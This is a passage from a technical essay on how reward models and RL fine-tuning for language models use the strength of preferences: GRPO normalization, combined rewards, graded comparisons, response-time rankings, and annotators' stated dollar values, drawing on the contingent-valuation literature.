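| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 5 | −0.93, −0.46, 1.39 |

GRPO keeps the relative spacing of rewards within a group but discards their unit. With only two responses, it discards the spacing too, because the better response gets 1 and the other gets −1, whatever the gap between their rewards (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025, *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*).

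The third row shows that GRPO can undo the shrinking of reward differences that slowed Pythia down. But if those differences of 0.01 are only noise, GRPO enlarges the noise just as much. It also removes the common scale needed to weigh gains on one prompt against losses on another. For example, a group of medical answers whose rewards differ by 100 points and a group of recipes whose rewards differ by 0.2 can produce identical advantages.

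GRPO divides rewards by each prompt's standard deviation, which removes information about how reward sizes compare across prompts. How much this matters depends on where the rewards came from. Ordinary pairwise comparisons never established a common unit, so GRPO may be discarding little of value. If a developer has paid annotators to judge how much each improvement matters, GRPO would discard much of that information. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts avoids the loss because it rescales every prompt's rewards by the same factor.

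The best-known criticism of dividing by the standard deviation concerns tasks where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the standard deviation is small when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. They call this a "question-level difficulty bias". Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, drops this division and a separate division by response length. In their experiment, it made incorrect answers substantially shorter. This is weak evidence about the effect of the standard deviation, though, because they removed both divisions at once and the other one directly affects length.

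Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the effect exactly. If *k* of *G* answers are correct, the standard deviation is

σ = √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*.

The update moves the model from its incorrect answers towards its correct ones, by an amount proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Weight with division (σ) | Weight without division (σ²) |
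|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An evenly split question gets the most weight with or without the division, but the division narrows the gap. A question with one correct answer gets 66 percent as much weight as an evenly split one, instead of 44 percent. In large groups, the division means that training maximizes 2 arcsin √*p* for each question, where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, instead of *p* itself. Raising *p* from 5 to 10 percent then counts nearly twice as much as raising it from 50 to 55. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on a collection of 215,608 maths problems, the division increases the share of training weight on the easiest and hardest problems from 13.9 to 24.7 percent.

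This is a bias if every additional correct answer is worth the same, but a developer may care more about problems the model can barely solve. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* also argues that the division speeds up training by adapting the step size to each prompt. Removing the division would not remove every distortion related to difficulty, since *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct answers to hard questions with or without it.

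The case against the division is stronger when luck affects the reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that the division makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain outcomes. To see how this can happen, suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a group contains two forecasts, one of 70 percent and one of 90 percent, and the reward is minus the squared error.

| | Forecast of 70% | Forecast of 90% |
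|---|---|---|
| Reward if the event happens | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Reward if it doesn't | −0.49 | −0.81 |
| Average reward | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Average advantage under GRPO | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The overconfident forecast beats the accurate one 70 percent of the time, but it occasionally does very badly, so the accurate forecast earns more on average. GRPO reduces each result to a win or a loss, so training favours the overconfident forecast even though its average reward is lower.

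### Adding several rewards together

Developers often add separate rewards together, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Even best-of-n sampling then depends on the size of each reward. If one response scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 0 and 1, the first has the higher total, 2 to 1. Tripling the safety scores gives the second the higher total, 3 to 2, although each reward still ranks the two responses in the same order.

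Wang and colleagues designed their transformation partly for this situation. Suppose one response beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45 percent of the time on helpfulness and 99 percent on harmlessness. Their Bradley-Terry scores both total 4.4, so penalized training favours neither. After the transformation, adding the rewards amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. With β = 1, training multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by 1.8.

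The product is the probability that a response is good in both respects, if the two judgments are independent. A very high score for harmlessness can no longer make up for an unhelpful answer. The transformed sum gave better results than the plain sum at every penalty strength tested. Wang and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted responses that were good in both respects; they did not derive it from the comparisons.

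GRPO makes adding rewards together harder to control. When developers add the rewards before normalizing, the rewards that vary most dominate, as *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) notes. *BalCapRL* (2026) also proves that different combinations of rewards with the same total lead to the same update.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task with two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and two responses per group. A group with totals of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a group with totals of 0 and 2, even though the better response in the second group meets both goals. The paper's method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, so the second group's advantages are twice as large as the first group's.

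The methods were tested by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to use software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the model used the right tool correctly, and another, 0 or 1, checked the format. The results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
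| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. The rewards' different ranges may also have contributed, since the format reward could change the total by only 1 point, while the other reward could change it by 6. With the division, the format reward gets full weight whenever the responses in a group differ only in format.

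A developer who normalizes each reward separately is still choosing weights. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes this normalization as an implicit weighting. It gives every reward that varies within a group the same spread, even if the differences in that reward are trivial.

Explicit weights don't always work as intended either. In another experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for solving maths problems correctly and for keeping its responses under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Keeping responses short was so much easier to learn than solving the problems that the model learned it first at almost any weight.

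With equal weights, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1. The researchers therefore tried giving the length reward only to correct answers, so that a short correct answer scores 2, a long correct one 1 and any wrong one 0. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but it also raised the share of responses over the length limit from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Under this rule, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one at any weight, and the weight only affects how much brevity counts among correct answers.

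## Asking annotators how much better one response is

Developers can ask annotators directly how much better one response is than another. In a graded comparison, annotators choose between answers such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Developers then have to turn those words into numbers, and the method they use changes what the reward model learns.

### Three ways to use a grade

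Let *d* be the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and let *m* be the annotator's grade, coded as 1, 2 or 3. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(*d*), where σ(*d*) is the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice. A developer can use the grade in this loss as a margin or a weight, or drop the loss and train the model to predict the grade directly.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Meaning of "much better" (*m* = 3) |
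|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(*d* − *m*) | The winner should lead by more than 3 |
| Scaled | −*m* log σ(*d*) | The choice counts as three votes |
| Regression | (*d* − *m*)² | The winner should lead by exactly 3 |

Meta used the margin loss for its Llama 2 models in 2023. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scaled loss and compared it with the margin loss.

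Suppose ten annotators judge the same pair, and nine prefer the first response. The table shows the gap that minimizes each loss, depending on the grades they give.

| Grades | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten say "slightly better" | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| All ten say "much better" | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The nine say "much", the dissenter "slightly" | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

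The margin loss adds roughly the grade to the reward gap that the votes alone would give. One step of the grading scale therefore counts as much as one unit of log odds, although nothing in the data connects the two. Regression predicts the average grade instead of using the odds, and counts dissenting votes as negative. *PrivacyAlign* similarly trains a model to predict its annotators' average vote.

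Under the scaled loss, the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' total weights. In the last row, that ratio is 27 to 1. If both sides give the same grade, it cancels out of the ratio and has no effect on the gap. The scaled loss therefore uses a grade as the weight of a vote rather than as a distance.

Graded comparisons can distinguish correcting the typo from correcting the medical error, since annotators would presumably call the first correction slightly better and the second much better. The margin loss and regression carry that difference into the scores. With the scaled loss, if everyone prefers both corrections, both score gaps grow without limit, and the gap for the medical correction only grows faster.

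All three methods also assume that "much better" is three times as large a difference as "slightly better". Doubling every grade would leave the best scores unchanged under the scaled loss and double them under regression. Under the margin loss, it would change the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, so a developer who uses that loss has to choose the right values for the grades as well as the right ratios.

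### What annotators mean by "much better"

Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators were to choose "much better" (3) if one answer is correct and the other isn't, and "better" (2) if both are correct but one is clearer. For the question about the sky, A would beat B by 2 and B would beat C by 3, but A would beat C by only 3 because 3 is the highest score.

Scores of 5, 3 and 0 for A, B and C meet all three margins. Regression on the grades can't fit them exactly, because A would have to lead C by both 3 and 5. It instead gives leads of 1.3 for A over B, 2.3 for B over C and 3.7 for A over C. The end of the scale distorts the spacing of the fitted scores even if annotators grade perfectly consistently.

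The guidelines also define the grades by comparing responses to the same prompt. "Much better" applies whenever one response follows all the instructions and the other doesn't, whatever the instructions were about. In the guidelines' example, the prompt asks for list items marked with lower-case letters, and the losing response uses capitals and also gets some facts about respiration wrong. An annotator can't give a higher grade when the better response corrects a dangerous drug dose. So grades make improvements easier to compare across prompts, but they don't provide a common unit.

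Annotators could not declare a tie. Under the guidelines, they had to prefer the shorter response if the two seemed otherwise equal, so a rating of "slightly better" sometimes means only that the response was shorter.

### Ratings and grades for the same responses

Wang and colleagues wanted to find out whether ratings or comparisons make better training data. Earlier studies couldn't settle this because their ratings and comparisons came from different prompts and responses. Wang's annotators saw a prompt with two responses, rated each response on several qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and then said which was better and by how much. Three to five people judged most pairs.

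The comparisons agreed closely with the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the grade and the difference in helpfulness ratings. This is much better agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, but the same people gave both answers in one sitting, with both responses in front of them. Since the ratings were already a joint evaluation, we can't tell from this project whether the agreement would hold if annotators rated each response separately.

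The comparisons added some detail, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. The ratings also offer a rough check on the spacing of the grades. "Slightly better" most often went with a difference of one rating point, and the strongest preferences nearly always went with a difference of three or four. Coding the grades as 1, 2 and 3 therefore roughly matches how the annotators used the ratings, but this supports the coding only if the rating points are themselves equally spaced.

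The researchers cleaned the comparisons heavily before training. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar grades and rounded the result. They dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which even those three grades were more than two points apart, and another 22 percent whose average rounded to zero. This raised a measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88. Discarding the grades that disagreed was bound to raise agreement, so the 0.88 measures agreement in the cleaned data, not the reliability of the annotators.

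### Small gains on an old benchmark

The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better response higher.

| Training method | From the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | |
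| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little if training uses the strength of the preferences. Regression and the scaled loss scored only 0.3 points apart. With about 3,000 test questions, each score has a standard error of about half a point from chance alone. The researchers also tried several learning rates and checkpoints for each method and reported the best result on RewardBench itself, which favours lucky results.

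The scaled loss's lead of 1.2 points over the ordinary loss is larger, and the scaled loss also led by 1 point when training started from the regression model. The grades evidently helped, but RewardBench scores only the order of responses, so it can't show whether the reward model learned the right distances between them.

The gain may have come from giving doubtful pairs less weight. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators make more mistakes about slight differences than about large ones, and the scaled loss gives slight differences a third of the weight of large ones. In their tests, doubtful labels had an effect comparable to this gain. Putting back the pairs with widely spread grades lowered the best scaled model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and averaging all the annotators' grades instead of the three most similar lowered it further, to 92.3.

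The failure of the margin loss supports the same conclusion. HelpSteer2-Preference has one final grade per pair, so no finite gap between the two scores minimizes the ordinary, margin or scaled loss. How strongly each loss pushes the scores apart during training therefore matters more. The table shows the slope of each loss at different points.

| Current gap | Grade | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
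|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slightly better | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Much better | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −3 (wrong order) | Much better | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

Wang and colleagues blame cases like the third row, where the model gets the order right but the margin loss is 2.13, against 0.94 for the scaled loss. They think the larger loss could drive the model away from a correct prediction. The slopes don't support this explanation, because they are almost equal in that row and both widen the gap in the right direction. The losses differ more in the other rows graded "much better". There, the margin loss keeps widening gaps that are already large, while the scaled loss concentrates on clear preferences that the model still gets wrong, which is a better use of training if the test counts only order.

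The published ablations omit two tests of the grades. The first would shuffle the grades among the pairs to show whether they contribute to the scaled loss's results at all. The second would ignore the grades and weight pairs by how well annotators agreed, which would then show whether the grades do more than mark reliable labels.

Combining the two kinds of data gave the best result, 93.7, and exaggerating the changes made in the second stage of training raised it to 94.1. Some of this gain comes from having more labels for each response. A second stage that used the old ratings, converted into comparisons, scored 92.9, which was no improvement, so the gain doesn't come only from training longer. Training on comparisons first and ratings second lowered the result to 92.2, possibly because the comparison stage then produces scores between about −35 and 5, far from the ratings' range of 0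 to 4.

The scaled loss's advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers used DPO to train chatbots directly on the comparisons. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of nearly three points. All three scored below the starting model's 55.7, although they beat it on two other tests.

The score of 94.1 was the highest on RewardBench in October 2024, but the benchmark has since lost much of its value. Because of known contamination of the training data, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a second average that excludes RewardBench and covers three newer benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which came within 0.3 points of Wang and colleagues' best model on RewardBench, averages only 57.8 on those three. GPT-4o scores 7 points lower than Skywork on RewardBench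 but averages 66.2 on the same three.

The best model in the same paper averages 68.9. It predicts a probability for each of several ordered ratings instead of a single score. Some of its training responses are labeled "good", "normal" or "bad", which confines them to one part of the scale. Those labels raised the average by 0.3 to 1 point, depending on model size. This is another small gain from information about quality levels, and it doesn't require anyone to say how far apart the levels are.

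### When regression won by thirteen points

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 40 smaller language models and got a very different result. They trained each model twice, once by regression on the HelpSteer2 ratings and once on the comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the 40 models, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 points.

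They suggest that the gap is smaller for stronger models, which would explain why it nearly disappeared at 70 billion parameters. Their full results, which the table averages by size, don't show this.

| Parameters | Models | Bradley-Terry | Regression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 12 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 60.7 | 77.6 | 16.9 |
| 6 billion or more | 21 | 64.1 | 80.4 | 16.3 |

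The gap is smallest for the weakest models, probably because they learned little from either method. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the two strong models that Ahrabian and colleagues give as examples of a small gap, still have gaps of 10.4 and 15.8 points. The gap may well close somewhere between 10 and 70 billion parameters, but there is no sign of that in these data.

The missing grades can't explain much either. The 2025 study used the ordinary loss, while the claim that the methods were equal was based on the scaled loss. But in the 2024 study, the ordinary loss was only 1.5 points behind regression.

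Removing indistinguishable pairs is a more plausible explanation. The comparison data left out every pair without a clear winner, while the ratings kept both responses. A pair of responses that both deserve a 3 is useful to a regression model because it shows which differences don't matter. Bradley-Terry training could also use such pairs by counting each as half a win for each response, but neither study did this. Still, the 70-billion-parameter models lost little with the same pairs removed, so the removal can explain a 13-point gap only if smaller models depend far more on those pairs.

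The most likely explanation is that Bradley-Terry training went badly. On RewardBench's easiest category, where random guessing would score 50 percent, Falcon3-10B, the largest model in the study, scored 53.1 percent with Bradley-Terry training and 95.5 percent with regression. Ahrabian and colleagues also report more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry.

Some of the models may also have had too little training. With 64 examples per update, regression had roughly 600 updates, from two passes through about 20,000 rated responses, while Bradley-Terry had roughly 100, from one pass through fewer than 7,000 pairs. The 2024 study had a similar imbalance, but a 70-billion-parameter model that already judges responses well needs less training to become a good reward model.

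A later experiment supports this view. Kaufmann and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on a different dataset, using under 6,000 pairs with one vote each. They made three passes, with a learning rate at least three times as high. Their model scored 78.4 on RewardBench, after they excluded very long responses. In the 2025 study, the same language model scored 68.7 with Bradley-Terry and 83.2 with regression. A different training set-up and dataset therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between those two scores without any ratings or grades.

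The 2025 study shows that regression is easier to get right with a small dataset and a small model, which is useful to a developer with a limited budget. It doesn't show that annotators' ratings contain more true information about size than their comparisons do, because regression also had more examples, more updates and five ratings for each response.

### Ranking the comparisons themselves

Stated grades require annotators to share a sense of what "slightly" means, and collecting them takes effort. ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' method of inferring strength from signs such as response time, can do without them. Raw times are a poor measure because some people read faster than others and some texts are longer. The method therefore compares times only within similar groups, and uses only their order:

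1. It divides the comparisons into groups in which the signal should mean the same thing, for example all the choices by one annotator.
2. It sorts each group, or a small part of it, from the strongest preference to the weakest. With response times, the fastest choice comes first.
3. It adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
4. It trains the reward model to make these rankings probable.

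In the last step, the method builds the ranking from the top. A comparison's chance of coming next is e^*d* divided by the sum of e^*d* over all comparisons not yet placed, where *d* is again the gap between winner and loser. Every real comparison has to rank above the imaginary one, which keeps the gaps positive.

Suppose an annotator prefers A to C after one second and A to B after three. If the reward model's gaps are 2 for A over C and 1 for A over B, the probability of the ranking is

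e² / (e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + 1) = 0.49.

If the gaps are reversed, the probability is only 0.22. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives the two choices a combined probability of 0.64 either way, so it does not favor either set of gaps. When a group contains a single comparison, ResponseRank becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The method gets the spacing of the gaps from an assumed shape for the noise in the rankings, much as the Bradley-Terry model does. It does not assume that a choice taking three seconds is a third as strong as one taking one second, and it would treat three seconds and thirty alike.

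### Simulated annotators

The researchers first tested the method on simulated annotators, who chose faster when the gap between two items was larger and differed in overall speed. They trained a small network on 50 comparisons. To measure how well it predicted the size of the gaps, they correlated the true and predicted distances between pairs of items, ignoring which item was better. The table shows two simulations, one with no wrong choices and one with about 8 percent wrong.

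| Method | Size, no mistakes | Order, no mistakes | Size, 8% mistakes | Order, 8% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.53 | 77.7% | 0.53 | 76.9% |
| ResponseRank | 0.67 | 82.1% | 0.68 | 80.8% |
| ResponseRank, one group for everyone | 0.42 | 73.3% | 0.38 | 71.0% |
| ResponseRank, shuffled times | 0.27 | 69.0% | 0.26 | 67.3% |

The last row is a permutation control, in which Kaufmann and colleagues kept the method and the choices but shuffled the times at random. The advantage disappeared, so the gain came from the times and not from a side effect of the new loss.

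That control does not separate size from reliability, because in the second simulation a fast choice was also more likely to be correct. The first simulation separates them because it contains no mistakes, and so no unreliable choices to down-weight. ResponseRank still improved both size and order there, which is the clearest case here of a reward model gaining from true information about size.

In the control, the method did worse than ignoring time altogether when the times were meaningless or when the times of fast and slow annotators were mixed together. In a third simulation, based on a standard psychological model of decisions, the times were noisier and the gain was smaller. The size correlation rose only from 0.50 to 0.56.

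In a separate test with simulated robots and cars, the researchers ranked comparisons by the true difference in points. The new reward models were usually slightly more accurate, and the systems trained on them usually performed better, but with only five runs each, most of the differences were within the margin of error. On a walking task, ResponseRank performed worse than Bradley-Terry at three of the four noise levels.

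### Four signals from real annotators

For real language data, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They trained on one randomly chosen vote per pair and measured preference strength by the time spent, the annotator's stated grade ("slight" or "clear"), or the agreement among all four. They used a random order as a control. The table gives averages over 30 runs on RewardBench and its harder successor, RewardBench 2.

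| Source of the ranking | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Stated grade | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four people | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Response times were no more useful than a random order. The recorded time included rating several qualities and writing a justification, as well as choosing. It correlated at 0.47 with text length but only at −0.08 with agreement, even among choices by the same person. Grouping by length as well weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. Kaufmann and colleagues think response times could still work in a project where annotators only choose, but nobody has tested that at this scale.

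Using the grades annotators stated raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. There were only two grades, and a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different grade, so the method had nothing to rank them against. The result is therefore weak evidence about finer grading scales, but it gives no reason to expect a large gain from asking annotators how much better one response is.

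Agreement produced a clear gain of 3 points, and the reward model matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30 percent fewer pairs. But each pair needed four judgments instead of one, so the total number of judgments nearly tripled.

Extra judgments alone don't account for the gain, because the ranking made better use of them than the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss did. When the researchers gave that loss the four people's average opinion as a target probability, which is close to training on every vote, the score fell by 0.4 points. Using agreement as the target raised it by 0.5 points. Neither change was significant.

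Correcting mistaken votes doesn't seem to be the explanation either. The agreement score ignores which response the majority preferred, so if the randomly chosen vote came from a lone dissenter, the method treated that vote as a strong preference. A version that moved such votes to the bottom of the ranking did slightly better on MultiPref itself but slightly worse on RewardBench 2.

Agreement may contain real information about size, or it may help by letting disputed pairs have small gaps. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because both lead to the same ranking. Agreement is also a doubtful measure of importance because using it would make the typo look about as important as the medical error, as Bradley-Terry scores do. Annotators' speed would have the same problem if they spot the typo quickly.

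## Asking annotators what an improvement is worth in money

Whitfill and Slocum, who prove that choices within prompts can't always identify the best model, suggest asking annotators how much money an improvement is worth. An annotator who has graded one correction "much better" has no higher grade left for a correction that could save a life. Dollar amounts have no upper limit, so the same annotator could offer 5 cents to have a typo fixed and $50 to have a drug dose fixed. Because both amounts are in dollars, they can be compared even though the prompts are unrelated.

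Economists call the amount a person says they would pay for something a *stated willingness to pay*. For decades they have used surveys that ask for this amount, a method known as *contingent valuation*, to value things nobody sells, such as the survival of a rare bird, and they have argued for almost as long about whether the answers mean anything.

### Prices for 25,000 improvements

Whitfill and Slocum released CardinalPrefs, a dataset of more than 25,000 judgments of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The five annotators were undergraduates and freelancers who earned about $15 an hour. For each prompt, they ranked the responses and entered the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one, though they never actually paid.

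Training uses the same squared-error loss as regression on grades, with the amount in place of the grade. To make annotators comparable, the researchers propose dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts. In their experiments, they applied this loss directly to the chatbot, in a variant of DPO they call CDPO.

The paper is inconsistent about whether annotators had a budget. According to a figure caption, they paid out of a fixed budget covering all prompts, but the instructions mention no budget and the conclusion lists one as future work. The dataset also mixes amounts of money with relative values. To get the relative values, the researchers gave a reference improvement the value 1, as a modulus, and asked annotators to value other improvements relative to it.

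Annotators said that naming an amount made each judgment 6 to 10 percent slower, which is a small delay if the amounts are useful. On a small separate set, annotators agreed about 67 percent of the time. This figure probably refers to which response they preferred, where guessing would give 50 percent. The paper gives no figure for agreement on the amounts, and nobody can calculate one from the training data because only one annotator priced each pair.

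### Five premises

The claim that these amounts show how much each improvement matters needs five premises:

1. A dollar is the same unit on every prompt.
2. Every extra dollar matters equally to the annotator.
3. The annotator converts value into dollars in the same way on every prompt.
4. After scaling, a unit means the same thing for every annotator.
5. Several improvements together are worth the sum of their separate values.

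If all five hold, an improvement priced at $5 is worth as much as five priced at $1 each, and a developer can choose between models by adding up prices.

Whitfill and Slocum rely mainly on the first premise, writing that "$5 is really worth 5 times more than $1". No rating scale has a fixed unit like this. But people can still use a fixed unit inconsistently. For example, their guesses at the height of a tree in metres can be very inconsistent.

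The paper explicitly assumes the second premise, which economists call quasi-linear utility. The assumption is reasonable for small sums, because spending 50 cents hardly makes anyone poorer, but it fails for the most important improvements. Someone with $1,000 can't offer $100,000 to avoid a fatal error, so the amounts bunch together at the top, much as grades do.

Most of the evidence against stated payments concerns the third premise. In the museum study of public issues, which issue people were judging explained only 4 percent of the variance in payments, compared with 23 percent in ranks. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people who name a sum are using dollars to express an attitude, meaning how strongly they feel. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1993), an earlier study of 16 threats to health and the environment, draws the same conclusion because average payments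 closely followed ratings of importance.

Longer surveys evidently didn't make dollar answers as steady as ratings. The museum visitors answered questions based on short headlines, which may have encouraged hasty answers, but Kahneman and colleagues also describe a study in which 190 people answered five detailed surveys over two sessions, two weeks apart. The median correlation between two of a person's rating scales was 0.69, while the median between ratings and payments was 0.51.

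An annotator can also be consistent and still mislead the developer. Suppose correcting a medical error is worth 9 and two smaller improvements are worth 4 each, so the correction is worth more than the other two combined. If the annotator's prices grow only as the square root of the value, they are 3, 2 and 2. These prices rank the individual improvements correctly, but adding them makes the two smaller ones seem worth more than the correction, 4 to 3.

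### What pairs, scaling and budgets repair

When annotators price the difference between two responses, nobody has to decide what a response of zero quality would be. Seeing both responses also helps annotators notice what the worse one lacks. But they still price one prompt at a time, and when people compare items from different categories, the item they would pay more for isn't always the one they would choose directly. An annotator who prices a better recipe at $1 and better tax advice at $2 may never have weighed one against the other.

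Dividing by each annotator's standard deviation removes their private unit, as it did for the loudness ratings. But it can't make the square-root prices linear, and it assumes that all annotators care equally in total about the pairs they happened to see.

That assumption can make annotators who agree appear to disagree. Suppose two annotators would both pay $1 for any ordinary improvement and $100 for the correction of a dangerous error. Each prices 100 pairs of responses, using a negative amount when the first response is better, so the amounts average about zero. The first annotator sees only ordinary improvements, while the second sees 99 ordinary improvements and one correction of a dangerous error.

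| | Standard deviation | Ordinary improvement after scaling | Dangerous error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1 | 1 | (none seen) |
| Second annotator | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |

After the scaling, the second annotator's ordinary improvements count a tenth as much as the first's. The dangerous error counts as much as ten of the first annotator's ordinary improvements, although both annotators would have said a hundred. Whitfill and Slocum justify the scaling with a theorem that multiplying every reward by a constant changes nothing. But the theorem requires the same constant for the whole dataset, and the scaling uses a different one for each annotator.

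A real fixed budget would help annotators compare improvements across prompts, because a dollar spent on the recipe would no longer be available for the tax advice. But every annotator would have the same total, so the budget wouldn't show whether they care equally. Annotators also couldn't divide a budget over thousands of pairs at once. They would have to work in batches, and the amount they spent on an improvement would depend on what else was in its batch.

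Giving people a budget doesn't guarantee sensible proportions either. In unpublished work by Kahneman and Ritov, people decided how much of a $40 contribution to divert to restoring a species in a nature preserve. The species varied in appeal and in how far their populations had fallen. Kahneman and colleagues report that a larger decline added about the same amount whatever the species, although losing half the population should add more for a well-loved species than for an obscure one. An annotator who priced responses this way would add the same sum for correcting three errors instead of one, whether they were typos or wrong drug doses.

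### More birds for the same money

*Insensitivity to scope* means that the amount people would pay does not grow with the amount of good done. In the best-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

Kahneman and colleagues think that people picture one typical case, perhaps a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, and decide how much to pay by how it makes them feel, so the number of birds hardly affects the amount. They list similar findings, including a British study in which preventing three times as many road injuries raised payments by only 29 percent.

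The amount people would pay can also depend on the order of the questions. Michael Kemp and Christopher Maxwell found that people would pay $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when asked about it alone. When other people first priced environmental protection as a whole and then divided that sum among narrower causes, they gave the same protection $0.29. Likewise, an annotator asked only about a corrected date might name a much larger sum than one who first priced "better answers to history questions" and then divided up the total.

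### The defence of contingent valuation

The defenders have good replies to several of these examples. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, objects that the Alaskan study tested question order rather than scope. Economic theory predicts that people will offer less for something after committing money to other causes, though a nearly 300-fold fall is still striking. In the bird survey, people also learned that the three numbers were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so an ecologist might have treated them as nearly the same problem. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, cites a repeat of the survey that used 1 and 10 percent of the population and found substantially different payments.

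The 1997 review also collects more than 30 studies in which separate groups priced a smaller and a larger version of something, and those pricing the larger version offered significantly more. This disproves the claim that people always ignore scope. Sometimes they ignore it for good reasons. For example, Californians offered less for a third rise in the level of Mono Lake than for the first two, because the third would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers.

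These tests only show whether payments rise, however, and Carson says plainly that they don't show how much payments should rise. In two large surveys that Carson considers exemplary, respondents were willing to pay almost twice as much for the larger programme as for the smaller one. In a study of drinking water by Carson and Robert Mitchell, payments rose by a factor of 4 when the risk was 600 times as high. It may be rational to pay less for each extra unit. But a reward model trained on the amounts treats their ratios as ratios in value, so a significant difference in the right direction is far from enough.

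The defenders' strongest evidence compares surveys with behaviour. People reveal what a lake is worth to them when they travel to it or pay more for a house beside it. Across 616 comparisons from 83 studies, Carson reports that survey values averaged 0.89 times the values inferred from behaviour, with a correlation of 0.78. In laboratory studies, hypothetical payments were typically 1.35 times real ones. A few of these studies found far larger ratios, so the exaggeration isn't constant. If it were, it would be harmless in CardinalPrefs, because dividing by the standard deviation would remove it.

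None of this evidence transfers easily to CardinalPrefs, because the defenders recommend a different kind of survey. They want respondents to answer yes or no to a stated price, and to believe that their answers will influence a real decision and that they will have to pay if the proposal goes ahead. In CardinalPrefs, annotators come up with the price themselves, and there is no real decision or payment.

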